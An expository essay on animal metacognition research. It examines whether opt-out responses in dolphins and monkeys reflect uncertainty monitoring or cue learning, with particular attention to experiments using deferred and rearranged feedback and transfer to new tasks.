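# Deferred and Rearranged Feedback in Animal Uncertainty-Monitoring Experiments

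## The opt-out response and the cue-learning explanation

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own cognitive states and the use of the result to control behavior. People do it all the time: a student in an exam skips the question she is unsure of and returns to it after the ones she knows. Comparative psychologists ask whether other animals do anything similar. Since animals cannot describe their doubts, researchers need a behavior that could stand in for the description, and the usual choice is an opt-out response. The animal works through a test of perception or memory that mixes easy and hard trials, and besides the ordinary answers it has one further response that skips the current trial. (The literature mostly calls this the uncertainty response, a name that assumes part of what the experiments set out to show.)

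Since 1995, researchers have given versions of the opt-out test to a dolphin, macaques, capuchin monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons, and some of these animals skip mainly the trials they would probably get wrong. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes. It also lists learned cue associations as a possible weakness of the opt-out method. An animal may skip hard trials because it registers its own uncertainty, or because past rewards and penalties have taught it which response, including skipping, to make to each stimulus. The second explanation, cue learning, involves no self-monitoring. Some experimenters tried to rule it out by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials and then delivering it out of order.

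### The sparse-dense task and the dolphin

In the sparse-dense discrimination, a monkey sees a box of lit pixels on a screen and classifies it as sparse or dense. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) describe a version for capuchins with 42 levels of density, in which "sparse" was correct for levels 1 to 21 and "dense" for levels 22 to 42. A correct answer earns food, and an error brings a timeout during which the animal can earn nothing. Boxes at the ends of the scale are easy to classify, but those near the boundary are so alike that the animal often errs. The animal's subjective breakpoint is the level at which it is equally likely to give either answer, and this may differ from the experimenter's boundary. The animal can also opt out of a trial. In the strictest form of the task, opting out brings no food and no timeout, and the next trial begins.

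A correctly answered trial took the capuchins about 3 seconds, so when the experimenters raised the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, one mistake could lose an animal up to 30 trials' worth of food. To get the most food, an animal should therefore answer at the ends of the scale and opt out in the middle, where the levels are hard. Researchers look for this peak in opt-outs.

In a 1995 experiment, a bottlenosed dolphin judged whether a tone was high or low. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) identifies the dolphin as Natua. On half the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and the "high" response was correct. On the rest it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and "low" was correct. According to *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009), the dolphin first learned to press one paddle for 2,100 Hz and another for anything lower,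 and the experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one at 1,200 Hz.

Natua, the dolphin, answered "low" to clearly low tones and "high" to the 2,100 Hz tone and to low tones very close to it. He gave the two answers equally often at about 2,080 Hz, his threshold. His opt-outs peaked near 2,085 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, and he rarely opted out when the tone was easy. Human listeners in the same experiment produced a nearly identical pattern. On easy trials Natua swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, while on hard ones he slowed, wavered, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated these behaviors, and the ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same way as his opt-outs.

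### Why the pattern does not settle the matter

Natua's performance counts as metacognition on a broad definition. The dolphin meets Hampton's four criteria: a primary behavior that experimenters can score, variation in its accuracy, a secondary behavior from which they can infer monitoring, and a demonstrated correlation between the two. These criteria don't specify what information he used, and Hampton distinguishes public from private mechanisms. A public cue is available to anyone who observes the stimulus or the animal's behavior. A private cue comes from the subject's own processing, giving the subject an advantage over onlookers. For example, if a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. But if a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, he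 can judge that about as well as you can.

Pitch is a public cue, and an onlooker with a frequency meter and a record of past sessions could have predicted fairly well when Natua would opt out. His hesitation is weaker evidence of uncertainty monitoring than it first seems. Smith, Jackson and Church treat it as a symptom of something like uncertainty, and it may be. But Hampton points out that an animal can vacillate simply because no answer comes readily, without judging that it does not know, and could then learn to opt out whenever it vacillates. Observers on the dock could also see the wavering, so it is another public cue.

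Smith and colleagues reply in the 2019 paper that no known auditory system could pick out a separate class of tones an eighth of a semitone wide when the tones come a minute apart and a trainer interacts with the animal between them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a dolphin has a special reaction to "the 2,085 Hz tone". It is a weaker objection to the idea that the animal's impressions of nearby pitches overlap and that it has learned roughly how rewarding each response is along the scale, because such an animal never has to recognize a threshold tone as distinct.

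### An animal that opts out without monitoring anything

Take an invented animal in the sparse-dense task. Food is worth 1 to it, a timeout costs it 2, and an opt-out is worth 0. Each box leaves it with an impression of density, which noise in its vision shifts a little up or down. For every level of impression it stores two numbers, the learned value of answering "sparse" and the learned value of answering "dense". Theorists call such a learned tendency to give a certain response to a certain stimulus its response strength. When an outcome arrives, the animal moves the number for the answer it has just given a tenth of the way toward that outcome:

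new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value)

Suppose the value of "dense" starts at 0 for a middling impression. The animal answers "dense" and gets a timeout, so the value drops to −0.2. The next time, it gets food and the value rises to −0.08, and then another timeout lowers it to about −0.27. Over many trials the value hovers around the average outcome. If a share *p* of the boxes that give this impression really are dense, the average for "dense" is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, and the average for "sparse" is (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*. The experimenter then introduces the opt-out, and on each trial the animal makes whichever response has the highest value.

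| Share of boxes that are dense, at this impression | Value of "sparse" | Value of "dense" | Value of opting out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | −1.85 | 0 | sparse |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.40 | 0 | sparse |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | opt out |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | opt out |
| 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0 | opt out |
| 0.80 | −1.40 | 0.40 | 0 | dense |
| 0.95 | −1.85 | 0.85 | 0 | dense |

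The animal opts out wherever *p* lies between one third and two thirds, which produces the peak in opt-outs at hard levels that researchers look for. More generally, if food has value *r* and a timeout carries a penalty of *c*, the animal opts out when the better answer has less than a *c*/(*r* + *c*) chance of being right. With *r* at 1, raising *c* from 2 to 5 raises the required chance from two thirds to five sixths and widens the opt-out zone, so even a sensible response to harsher penalties would not be evidence of monitoring.

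This animal never examines how sure it is. In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote (2009) distinguish between primary and secondary representations. The impression of density is a primary representation, an internal state that stands for the stimulus. Metacognition needs a secondary representation, which is about the primary one, such as "my impression of this box is a poor guide". The invented animal has only the impression and a record of what each answer has earned in its presence. The values in that record rise and fall with the chance of being right, so the record might be considered a kind of confidence, but the animal learned those values from food and timeouts. It has no reason to opt out at a given level until it has had many rewarded and penalized trials there.

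The capuchins in the 42-level task hardly used the opt-out, although the same six monkeys easily learned a companion task in which a "middle" response to boxes of intermediate density earned food. Even after the experimenters lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds and removed the easiest boxes, five of the six still barely opted out. Smith and colleagues conclude in the 2009 review that opting out must depend on something other than the associative learning behind the "middle" response. The comparison shows that a species can be good at cue learning and still rarely opt out. It is weaker evidence about the macaques that do opt out, because the "middle" response earned food and the opt-out earned nothing, and capuchins may give little weight to lost time.

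### Three sources and three remedies

The 2009 review identifies three features of opt-out experiments that support the cue-learning explanation: visible or audible stimuli that reliably cause errors, feedback after every trial, and direct rewards for opting out. The dolphin experiment was open to objection on all three, if the easy trial that followed an opt-out counts as a reward. Researchers can address each feature in a different way.

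Experimenters can avoid the problem of error-causing stimuli by using a task in which no single stimulus reveals how hard a trial is. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes one that Smith and his colleagues gave to monkeys in 1998. A monkey saw four pictures in succession, then a fifth, and judged whether the fifth had been among the four. The same pictures recurred across trials, sometimes in the list and sometimes not, and for each picture both answers sometimes brought food and sometimes a timeout, so no picture could become a signal that an error was likely. One monkey still opted out most for pictures from the list positions he remembered worst. In a related memory test by Hampton in 2001, macaques opted out far more often when the experimenter had shown them nothing to remember, although the waiting time was the same.

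Another approach is to make the judgment relational. In 1997 Shields, Smith and Washburn had macaques judge whether two boxes had the same pixel density. They used several absolute densities so that no particular density marked a hard trial. The monkeys opted out near the border between "same" and "different", and their response profile correlated at 0.98 with that of human participants.

None of these designs needs deferred feedback. If a picture predicts food and timeouts equally often, the animal can learn nothing useful about that picture, even when the outcomes arrive immediately. The memory tests do not rule out learning about an internal cue. Crystal and Foote argue that the strength of a fading memory trace can replace density in a response-strength account. On this account, the animal opts out when the trace is weak because answers given on weak traces have led to poor outcomes.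 An animal that used this private cue would be doing more than reacting to a picture, but it could still have learned from feedback how to respond to a weak trace.

Direct rewards for opting out are easier to remove, but many experimenters used them. In Foote and Crystal's 2007 experiment, rats that skipped a test of sound duration always got three pellets, while rats that took it got six for a correct answer and none for an error. Guessing at random would also have averaged three pellets, so a rat lost nothing on average by skipping the hardest tests. In *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008), Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to show that a rewarded opt-out can become modestly attractive, to the same degree at every stimulus level. The animal then opts out wherever its tendency to give either ordinary answer is weak.

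In *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006) removed the reward for opting out. Two macaques judged whether an array held more or fewer dots than a center value, which ranged from 3 to 7 across sessions and was never itself shown. Opting out brought no food, token, hint or easy trial, only another trial chosen at random. The monkeys erred most on arrays one dot away from the center value, and they also opted out most on those arrays. A second experiment confirmed that they were responding to number and not to the total lit area. This remedy, too, is independent of feedback timing, because opting out earns nothing whether the other outcomes come at once or later.

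A defender of cue learning can answer that an unrewarded opt-out still shortens the wait for the next reward, because no timeout ever follows it. Smith and colleagues reply in the 2009 review that an animal that always opted out would never eat, and one that opted out of easy trials would delay its food by several seconds each time. Opting out saves time only if the animal reserves it for hard trials, and they infer that such an animal must have some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error. They are right about when opting out saves time, but the inference does not follow. The invented animal opts out selectively using only stored values, and its opt-outs are worth exactly zero. It would behave the same way in the dot task if food and timeouts followed each answer directly.

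That leaves trial-by-trial feedback, which the invented animal needs in order to learn. To update a number, it has to know which impression and which answer the food or timeout belongs to, a problem that learning theorists call credit assignment. Immediate feedback solves this problem because the outcome follows the response that earned it, even when the stimuli are new or opt-outs are unrewarded. Experimenters cannot simply abolish reinforcement, because, as Hampton (2009) observes in *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, it is the only means of giving instructions to an animal without language. They can, however, postpone it and change its order. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) did this in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* by making macaques finish a whole block of sparse-dense trials before any food or timeout arrived.

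## Withholding and reordering feedback within one task

To obstruct credit assignment, an experimenter can delay outcomes, withhold them until the end of a block, reorder them, or omit them. These methods differ in how much an animal can still learn about which answer earned which outcome.

### Delayed, deferred, rearranged and absent feedback

Delayed feedback arrives some time after the response but before the next trial, so every outcome still belongs to exactly one answer. In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, Englund and Beran describe a 2015 experiment of this kind. Chimpanzees took memory tests on a computer, or matched photographs to lexigrams (printed symbols that stand for words). A few seconds after a correct answer, a dispenser in another area dropped food, which the chimpanzee lost if it wasn't there in time. Until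 then, it couldn't know whether its answer had been scored as correct. Setting off early helped it reach the food in time after a correct answer but wasted effort after a wrong one, and the chimpanzees set off early more often when they were right. Preschool children and some capuchins did the same.

Because of the delay, the chimpanzees cannot have walked to the dispenser in reaction to the outcome of the current trial. They could still learn across trials, because the food either dropped or didn't, and only one answer could have earned it. An animal that remembers its last answer for a few seconds can update a stored value, as the invented animal in the sparse-dense task did.

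With deferred feedback, the animal finishes several trials before it receives any outcome. If the experimenters then deliver the outcomes in the original order, the animal could still match each outcome to its trial, but it would have to remember what it saw and did on each trial and in what order.

To rearrange feedback, experimenters deliver all the rewards for a block first and all the penalties afterward, so the animal can learn how many of its answers were right and how many were wrong, but not which ones.

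Experimenters rarely withhold every outcome, since an animal that never earns anything has no reason to keep working. Shields, Smith and colleagues had monkeys classify boxes as dense or sparse without feedback and then bet on their answer. The bets offered different amounts of reward and risked different lengths of timeout. The monkeys used a two-level scale of bets appropriately, and one of them performed almost identically to the human participants. The monkeys had no feedback when they chose their bets, but they got some soon after, because the outcome of each bet depended on whether the classification was right.

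### A block of four trials

Englund and Beran illustrate deferred, rearranged feedback with a monkey that is correct on trial 1, wrong on trial 2, opts out of trial 3 and is correct on trial 4. Under the different schedules, the monkey would receive the following:

| Feedback | What the monkey receives |
|---|---|
| Trial by trial | Food after trial 1, a timeout after trial 2, nothing after trial 3, food after trial 4 |
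| Delayed | The same outcomes, each some seconds late |
| Deferred, in the original order | After trial 4: food, timeout, food |
| Deferred and rearranged | After trial 4: food, food, timeout |
| Absent | Nothing |

The rearranged summary would mislead a monkey that assumed the outcomes came in trial order. The monkey would correctly attribute the first pellet to trial 1, but it would attribute the second pellet to its error on trial 2 and the timeout to its correct answer on trial 4.

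A simpler learner might strengthen whatever it did last before food arrived. In this block, that is the answer on trial 4, which happens to be correct. If the monkey had instead been correct, opted out, been correct again and then made an error, the summary would be identical, but the food would strengthen the error.

Two correct answers, one error and one opt-out can occur in 12 orders, all of which produce this summary. If the monkey remembers which trial it skipped, it can narrow these to three, because any of its three answers could be the wrong one. It can't narrow them further from this summary alone, but a block without errors is unambiguous, and a learner might be able to combine evidence from many blocks.

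The monkey can still use the summary to judge its performance over the whole block. After a run of blocks with several timeouts each, it could learn that it is answering too readily and should opt out more. Englund and Beran give roughly this account of the task, in which the monkey needs a general sense of how well it can classify each box and can use the summaries to adjust its behavior in later blocks. But a monkey that learned only to opt out more often would skip easy and hard trials alike. To choose the right trials to skip, it needs some other information about difficulty.

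### Subjects, training and new density ranges

In 2006, Smith, Redford and colleagues tested humans and two rhesus macaques with deferred feedback. The participants first worked on the sparse-dense discrimination, then adjusted to doing it in blocks of four trials with summary feedback after each block. The monkeys received food for all their correct answers, then timeouts for all their errors. Opting out earned nothing, so the experiment removed direct rewards for opting out as well as trial-by-trial feedback. The difficulty of each trial still depended on the visible density of the box, a feature critics had objected to.

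The humans and one of the two monkeys opted out adaptively under these conditions. Smith and colleagues concluded that these opt-outs were independent of feedback and of reward history within the task. The human results are useful mainly as a check on the method, because a monkey's failure would have meant little if people had also been unable to opt out sensibly without immediate feedback. They are weaker evidence about how the successful monkey did so, since a person can reason in words about which boxes look ambiguous.

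The monkey might have learned the values of the hard densities near the boundary from immediate feedback, before the deferred feedback began, and used them in the later blocks. The experimenters therefore moved him to new sparse-dense tasks with different absolute densities, for example from a range of sparse boxes to a range of much denser ones. Values stored for particular densities are unreliable after such a move. If the ranges overlap, a box that counted as dense in the old range may count as sparse in the new one, and its old value then favors the wrong answer.

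In the new ranges, the monkey received only deferred, rearranged feedback on hard trials, and he continued to opt out adaptively. To teach him which boxes now counted as sparse and which as dense, the experimenters gave him brief periods of trial-by-trial feedback on the easiest boxes, at the two ends of the range. Smith and colleagues mention these periods only in a parenthesis in their 2009 review, but the periods deserve more attention because what the monkey learned from the easiest boxes could generalize to the harder ones between them.

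### Density Bins 6 and 13

The review's main evidence is one set of data from the successful monkey. The experimenters divided the densities into 26 bins, with "sparse" correct for Bins 1 to 13 and "dense" correct for Bins 14 to 26. But the monkey's subjective breakpoint, where he switched from "sparse" to "dense", was at Bin 9, so he mostly answered "dense" incorrectly for boxes slightly denser than that.

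As a result, two bins at similar distances from his breakpoint had very different payoffs. He was right on 95% of the trials he answered at Bin 6 but only 24% at Bin 13, yet he opted out equally often at both.

The monkey's own values are unknown, but the values used for the invented animal, 1 for food and −2 for a timeout, can illustrate how far this departs from reward history. With those values, if a share *a* of answers is right, the average outcome is 3*a* − 2. At the breakpoint the monkey gave the two answers equally often, so about half of them were right.

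| Density bin | Share right when he answered | Average outcome of answering | Distance from breakpoint | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 0.85 | 3 bins | As often as at Bin 13 |
| 9 | About 50% | −0.50 | 0 | Center of the opt-outs |
| 13 | 24% | −1.28 | 4 bins | As often as at Bin 6 |

Opting out has a value of 0 on this scale. An animal that skipped the trials with the worst record would therefore opt out most at Bin 13, less at Bin 9, and hardly at all at Bin 6. The monkey instead opted out most around Bin 9, and his opt-outs declined roughly symmetrically on either side. Across all the bins, Smith and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how often he opted out and how often his answers earned food.

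The border between Bins 13 and 14 illustrates the same point. Boxes in the two bins look nearly alike, but "dense" is always wrong in Bin 13 and always right in Bin 14. If the monkey answered "dense" about as often in both, his success rate would have jumped from 24% to about 76% between one bin and the next. Despite this abrupt change in reward history, his opt-outs simply went on declining with distance from Bin 9.

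The review presents these numbers as an example of the monkey's behavior under deferred, rearranged feedback, so they do not come from his initial training. They appear just after the description of the move to new density ranges, but the review does not identify which range they come from. If they come from the original range, he may already have had immediate feedback on hard boxes there. That earlier learning could have affected his choices, but it would not obviously explain the pattern. A monkey that had stored accurate values for boxes near Bin 13 should have answered "sparse" or opted out more often there, and he did neither.

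### Why the experimenters favored a decisional account

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with two decision criteria. The monkey's impression of each box falls somewhere on a scale from sparse to dense. He answers "sparse" if the impression falls below the lower criterion, answers "dense" if it falls above the upper one, and opts out if it falls between them. With the criteria on either side of Bin 9, impressions of boxes from that bin fall between them most often, and those of boxes from bins further away do so less often. Payoffs do not affect the choice on any single trial, so two bins with very different payoffs can produce the same number of opt-outs.

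The review presents this as the first such dissociation in research on animal uncertainty. By its account, an associative explanation predicts the most opt-outs where the reward history is poorest, but this monkey did not follow that pattern. The review argues that he organized the task into three response regions without trial-by-trial signals, and that their placement depended on how he himself divided the densities.

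This is a good argument against the idea that the animal kept an accurate record of payoffs for each density. The position of the breakpoint also fits the idea that he couldn't identify his errors from the rearranged summaries. With immediate feedback, he could have learned that answering "dense" at Bins 10 to 13 kept leading to timeouts, and shifted his breakpoint toward the true boundary. But this is only suggestive, because immediate feedback doesn't always correct a misplaced breakpoint. The dolphin Natua received an outcome after every trial and still switched answers at about 2,080 Hz, well below the 2,100 Hz tone.

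The two-criterion account also fits the data less well than the comparison of 95% with 24% might suggest. At Bin 13, the monkey answered "dense" on 76% of the trials he attempted, since every wrong answer there was "dense". He was more consistent at Bin 6, where he answered "sparse" on 95% of attempted trials. If he opted out whenever he was torn between the two answers, one might expect somewhat more opt-outs at Bin 13, but he opted out equally often at both. Distance from the breakpoint predicts his opt-outs much better than reward history does, but it may not measure his indecision exactly.

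The account also doesn't establish how the monkey came to have his criteria. In the same review, Smith and colleagues defend models of this type against critics who take a good fit as evidence of simple association. They point out that the scale in the model could represent either response strength or conscious confidence, and that nobody knows how an animal or a person sets the criteria. This also limits what they can infer from the monkey's curves. A symmetrical peak around Bin 9 shows where he was undecided, but an animal could become undecided there because two learned tendencies are equally weak.

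Englund and Beran describe the mismatch as a metacognitive illusion. The monkey skipped boxes he was good at classifying and attempted others he was bad at, much as a student who has misunderstood a rule can feel sure of wrong answers. They argue that this could not have happened if reward and punishment histories had controlled the opt-outs. That is true if the monkey stored those histories accurately, but if he credited outcomes to the wrong trials, the histories he stored could also have differed from the real payoffs. Assigning credit at random, however, would have made the values for different densities more alike, and it is hard to see how similar values could produce an orderly peak at his breakpoint.

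The mismatch also makes the result harder to classify as metacognition. Hampton's criteria for metacognitive behavior include a correlation between the animal's accuracy and its secondary behavior, here opting out. In these data, the rate of food for answering at a given density is the monkey's accuracy there, so if his opt-outs had essentially no relationship with reward, they had essentially none with accuracy either. One can reply that he was monitoring how clear each decision was, the only thing available to him. Without feedback on individual trials, he had little way of knowing that his breakpoint was in the wrong place, but he could still register that a box was close to it. The clarity of a decision is a good guide to accuracy only if the breakpoint is near the true boundary.

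### One monkey out of two

One monkey that opts out selectively without trial-by-trial feedback on the hard trials is enough to refute the claim that no monkey can, provided that he had no other way to learn which trials to skip. Smith and colleagues use the result this way when they write that animals have gone beyond basic associative mechanisms "not every time, but sufficiently for the relevant existence proofs". The monkey's success is unlikely to be luck, because the argument relies on the pattern of his responses across 26 bins and he continued to opt out adaptively in new density ranges.

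One success in two macaques is almost no evidence of how common the ability is. Even if the two were a random sample of their species, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that could do this would run from about 1% to 99%. They were not a random sample, since both were specially trained laboratory animals.

The other monkey's failure is difficult to interpret. He may have been unable to monitor his uncertainty, or he may have monitored it but not learned to use the opt-out when it earned nothing. He may also have lost track of what the task required, because he had to wait until the end of a block for food and then received it in an order unrelated to his answers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that removing reinforcement from uncertain situations is somewhat artificial. In ordinary life, animals learn that they lack knowledge partly through errors and penalties, and the researchers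 consider this learning a valid part of metacognition. A monkey that needs such lessons to recognize its own uncertainty could fail under deferred feedback and still have some capacity for monitoring.

Later summaries have tended to drop these qualifications. Englund and Beran write of "monkeys" that opted out of densities they could classify well, although only one of the two opted out successfully. Smith and colleagues (2019) cite the experiment as showing that animals can opt out effectively without immediate reinforcement, so the response cannot be conditioned to difficult stimuli. The new density ranges support this for direct conditioning on the hard boxes, but they do not rule out learning from the easiest boxes, for which the monkey did receive immediate feedback.

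The successful monkey also sorted boxes of pixels by density throughout, even in the new ranges, so he could carry over a habit of opting out when the density fell between the two ends of the scale. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues made such a habit less useful by moving monkeys between qualitatively different tasks.

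## Transfer to new tasks under deferred feedback

In a transfer test, an animal learns to use the opt-out in one task and then moves to another with entirely new stimuli. The experimenter examines the first trials on which it can opt out. An animal that had only learned to opt out of particular stimuli would have no basis for choosing which of these trials to skip, so if it skips the hard ones straight away, it must have learned something more general.

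The total number of opt-outs is weak evidence that uncertainty monitoring has transferred to a new task, because an animal might carry over a habit of skipping one trial in five regardless of difficulty. Suppose the new task has 40 hard trials, on which the animal would be right half the time, and 60 easy ones, on which it would be right 95% of the time. If it answered them all, it would get 77 right. Skipping 20 trials at random would leave its accuracy on the other 80 at about 77%, while skipping 20 hard ones would raise it to about 84%.

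### Why a new task is not enough

Changing the task removes old associations, but an animal that gets feedback after every answer can quickly form new ones. Suppose the invented animal from the sparse-dense task faces a new discrimination with the same payoffs, its stored values all start at 0, and it answers when answering and opting out are tied. At an impression where both answers are equally likely to be right, if its first answer is wrong, the value of that answer falls to −0.2 and the animal switches to the other. If the other answer is also wrong the first time, both values are below the value of opting out, which is 0, so the animal opts out from then on. Early successes can postpone this, but on average it takes only about five answers. At an easy level, one of the two answers usually keeps earning food, so the animal keeps giving it. With ten distinguishable levels that come up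 equally often, a peak in opt-outs would appear after roughly 50 trials.

An experimenter who pools several hundred trials from the new task could easily mistake relearning from feedback for transfer. The first one or two trials at each level are free of this relearning, but they are too few to draw a reliable curve. Deferring and rearranging feedback gives the experimenter more usable trials, but only if it stops the animal from working out which answers brought the timeouts.

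Subias and colleagues list transfer tests and deferred feedback as separate ways to control for associative learning. Couchman and colleagues combined them in 2010. They gave humans and monkeys different kinds of uncertainty-monitoring tasks in succession, so that many of the cues an animal might have learned in one task were missing from the next. Participants completed blocks of trials with only summary feedback, as in the 2006 experiment by Smith and colleagues. According to Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, opting out earned no concrete reward.

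Both humans and monkeys still declined the most difficult trials. A monkey that has learned how rewarding each answer is along one scale might adjust that knowledge when the experimenter shifts the range, as in the move from sparser to denser boxes, but it can't do so when the next task requires a different kind of judgment. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, grants that selective opting out does not depend on trial-by-trial feedback, but argues that simple reinforcement learning can explain it.

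Couchman and colleagues claim to have eliminated many associative cues, but some remain. Any series of opt-out tasks has to keep the same opt-out, or the animals would have to relearn what it does, and it usually keeps the same food and timeouts. An animal can't use these to decide which trials to skip, because they are the same on hard and easy trials. The animal's own hesitation is a more serious problem because it occurs in any task with hard trials. An animal that had learned to opt out whenever it hesitates, as Hampton suggested the dolphin might have, could carry this habit from one task to the next.

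### What a monkey could carry into a new task

Suppose a monkey has learned to opt out in a density task and now has to judge whether a tone is short or long. There are 20 durations, and the hardest ones lie next to the boundary between "short" and "long". The monkey could carry over a link between the opt-out and particular densities, a general rule such as "opt out in the middle of the range", or a tendency to opt out when it feels uncertain. The table gives the prediction for each possibility in the first blocks, with the boundary in two different positions, assuming that the monkey's breakpoint is close to the boundary.

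| What the monkey brings with it | Boundary between durations 10 and 11 | Boundary between durations 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to particular densities | Opt-outs unrelated to duration | Opt-outs unrelated to duration |
| A "middle of the range" rule | Peak near 10 and 11 | Peak near 10 and 11 |
| A response to felt uncertainty | Peak near 10 and 11 | Peak near 5 and 6 |

Couchman and colleagues' design is best at ruling out the explanation that an animal has only linked opting out to particular densities. Such an animal would have no reason to opt out more on some tones than on others in the new task, so selective opt-outs there exclude that possibility wherever the boundary lies.

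The "middle of the range" rule is harder to exclude. If the boundary is in the middle of the scale in every task, the rule works in every task, however different the stimuli look. The monkey only needs to notice that the stimuli form a scale and where its ends are, which brief training on the easiest stimuli would show it.

An experimenter can separate this rule from felt uncertainty by moving the boundary off center, but this is awkward to combine with deferred feedback. If the monkey gets immediate feedback only on the shortest and longest tones, it has no reason to switch answers between durations 5 and 6, and will probably switch about halfway along the scale. The experimenter could instead train the monkey on durations 1 and 2 and durations 9 to 20, and save 3 to 8 for the deferred phase. The middle of the gap would then be at the boundary, well away from the middle of the whole range.

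Some of the earlier results count against the middle rule. The successful monkey in 2006 centered his opt-outs on Bin 9, well to the sparse side of the middle of the range. But if the same number of extra pixels looked like a smaller increase to him in a dense box than in a sparse one, the middle of the range as he perceived it might have been near Bin 9. The dolphin's opt-outs are harder to reconcile with the rule, because they peaked almost at the top of his range of tones. He received feedback after every trial, so his behavior is evidence against the middle rule but not against cue learning in general.

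*The Psychological Organization of “Uncertainty” Responses and “Middle” Responses* (2009), by Beran, Smith and colleagues, reports that capuchins easily learned the "middle" response but neglected the opt-out. This result can support either side. Monkeys can evidently treat the middle of a scale as a category, at least within one task, so macaques could realistically be using the rule. But recognizing the middle was not enough to make the capuchins opt out there.

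Macaques have also opted out selectively when the stimuli formed no obvious scale, as in the picture-memory test of 1998, so the middle rule can't explain everything they do with an opt-out. It could still explain their behavior in a series of tasks where the stimuli do form a scale and the hard ones are in the middle.

### Weak tendencies and felt uncertainty

Moving the boundary off center would still leave a simpler alternative to felt uncertainty. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church describe an associative model in which the strength of the two ordinary answers declines exponentially from the ends of the scale toward the middle. The opt-out has the same strength everywhere, and a simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest. They fitted the model to a macaque that classified 60 levels of density with feedback after each answer. The best fit had a decay rate of 0.101 per level and an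 opt-out strength of 0.108. If the ordinary answers start with a strength of 1 at each end, they fall to 0.108 about 22 levels in, because

e^(−0.101 × 22) ≈ 0.108

The simulated animal therefore opts out for impressions from roughly Level 23 to Level 38.

When this simulated animal moves to the tone task, what it learned about "sparse" and "dense" no longer helps, but the strength of the opt-out was not specific to density, so it can stay at 0.108. The animal then learns from a few easy tones to answer "short" at one end and "long" at the other. These tendencies generalize to similar tones but weaken toward the boundary, and where both fall below 0.108, the animal opts out. It would opt out on the first hard tone it heard, before it had received food or a timeout for any hard tone. It would do this without linking the opt-out to particular stimuli, following a rule about the middle of the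 range, or judging its own uncertainty.

Subias and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, which they call response competition: an animal with only a weak motivation to choose any answer may fall back on opting out. They explain that researchers can control for this by offering the opt-out or bet before the test, or the bet after the animal has answered, so that neither competes with the answer. Changing the task doesn't control for response competition, because it can occur in any new task that offers the opt-out and the answers together.

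A weak tendency might be called a kind of uncertainty, since it is a private cue that often indicates an answer is likely to be wrong, but an animal can act on it merely because another response is stronger at that moment. To show that the animal responds to uncertainty as such, an experimenter would need a case where the strength of its tendencies does not predict its chance of being right.

### Why monitoring does not guarantee transfer

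Whether an animal that monitors its uncertainty will transfer at once depends on what it monitors. Suppose it opts out when a stimulus falls between two criteria on the density scale, as in the decisional account of the 2006 monkey. Criteria for density can't be applied to the duration of a tone, so if the task changes to judging duration, the animal has to place two new criteria and might need practice to do so.

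Immediate transfer requires a measure that doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose that an animal's impression of a stimulus is *x*, its breakpoint is *b*, and the noise in its impressions has standard deviation *σ*. If the breakpoint is in the right place, the noise is normally distributed and all stimulus levels in the region are equally common, the chance that the animal's preferred answer is right is

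Φ(|*x* − *b*| / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the invented animal's payoffs, it should opt out when this chance is below two thirds. That happens when its impression is within about 0.43*σ* of its breakpoint. If its noise is 3 levels in a density task, it should opt out within about 1.3 levels of the breakpoint. If its noise is 40 milliseconds in a duration task, it should opt out within about 17 milliseconds. The distances differ, but the rule to opt out below a two-thirds chance of being right is the same in both tasks.

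To carry over this rule, an animal would need some sense of how noisy its impressions are in the new task, which experience with density can't give it. It might get this from how much its impression fluctuates while it looks or listens, or from how long it takes to settle on an answer. Both cues to uncertainty apply to many kinds of judgment, and they are the most interesting candidates for what a monkey transfers. But a learned habit of opting out after long hesitation would also use the second cue, so even perfect transfer would not show how the animal came to respond to it.

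Success in one task after another is also weaker evidence of a common process than immediate transfer between tasks. Subias and colleagues point out that animals might use different strategies in tests with different protocols. A monkey could opt out sensibly in each of several tasks by avoiding stimuli near the middle of the scale in one and by using its own hesitation as a cue in another. They suggest having animals switch between tasks within a single session, which could help show whether the animals use a single flexible strategy. If hard trials from a density task and a tone task came in random order, the monkey would have less chance to form a separate habit for each.

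### What Couchman and colleagues concluded

Couchman and colleagues cautiously suggest that the monkeys' opt-outs could reflect a higher-level decision process that monitors cognition but need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness. Such a process could be what Subias and colleagues call procedural metacognition, in which feelings of uncertainty guide behavior without any concept of a mental state. Declarative metacognition would require the animal to attribute mental states to itself, and opting out appropriately in a new task is not evidence that it does. Some researchers doubt that procedural metacognition should be called metacognition at all.

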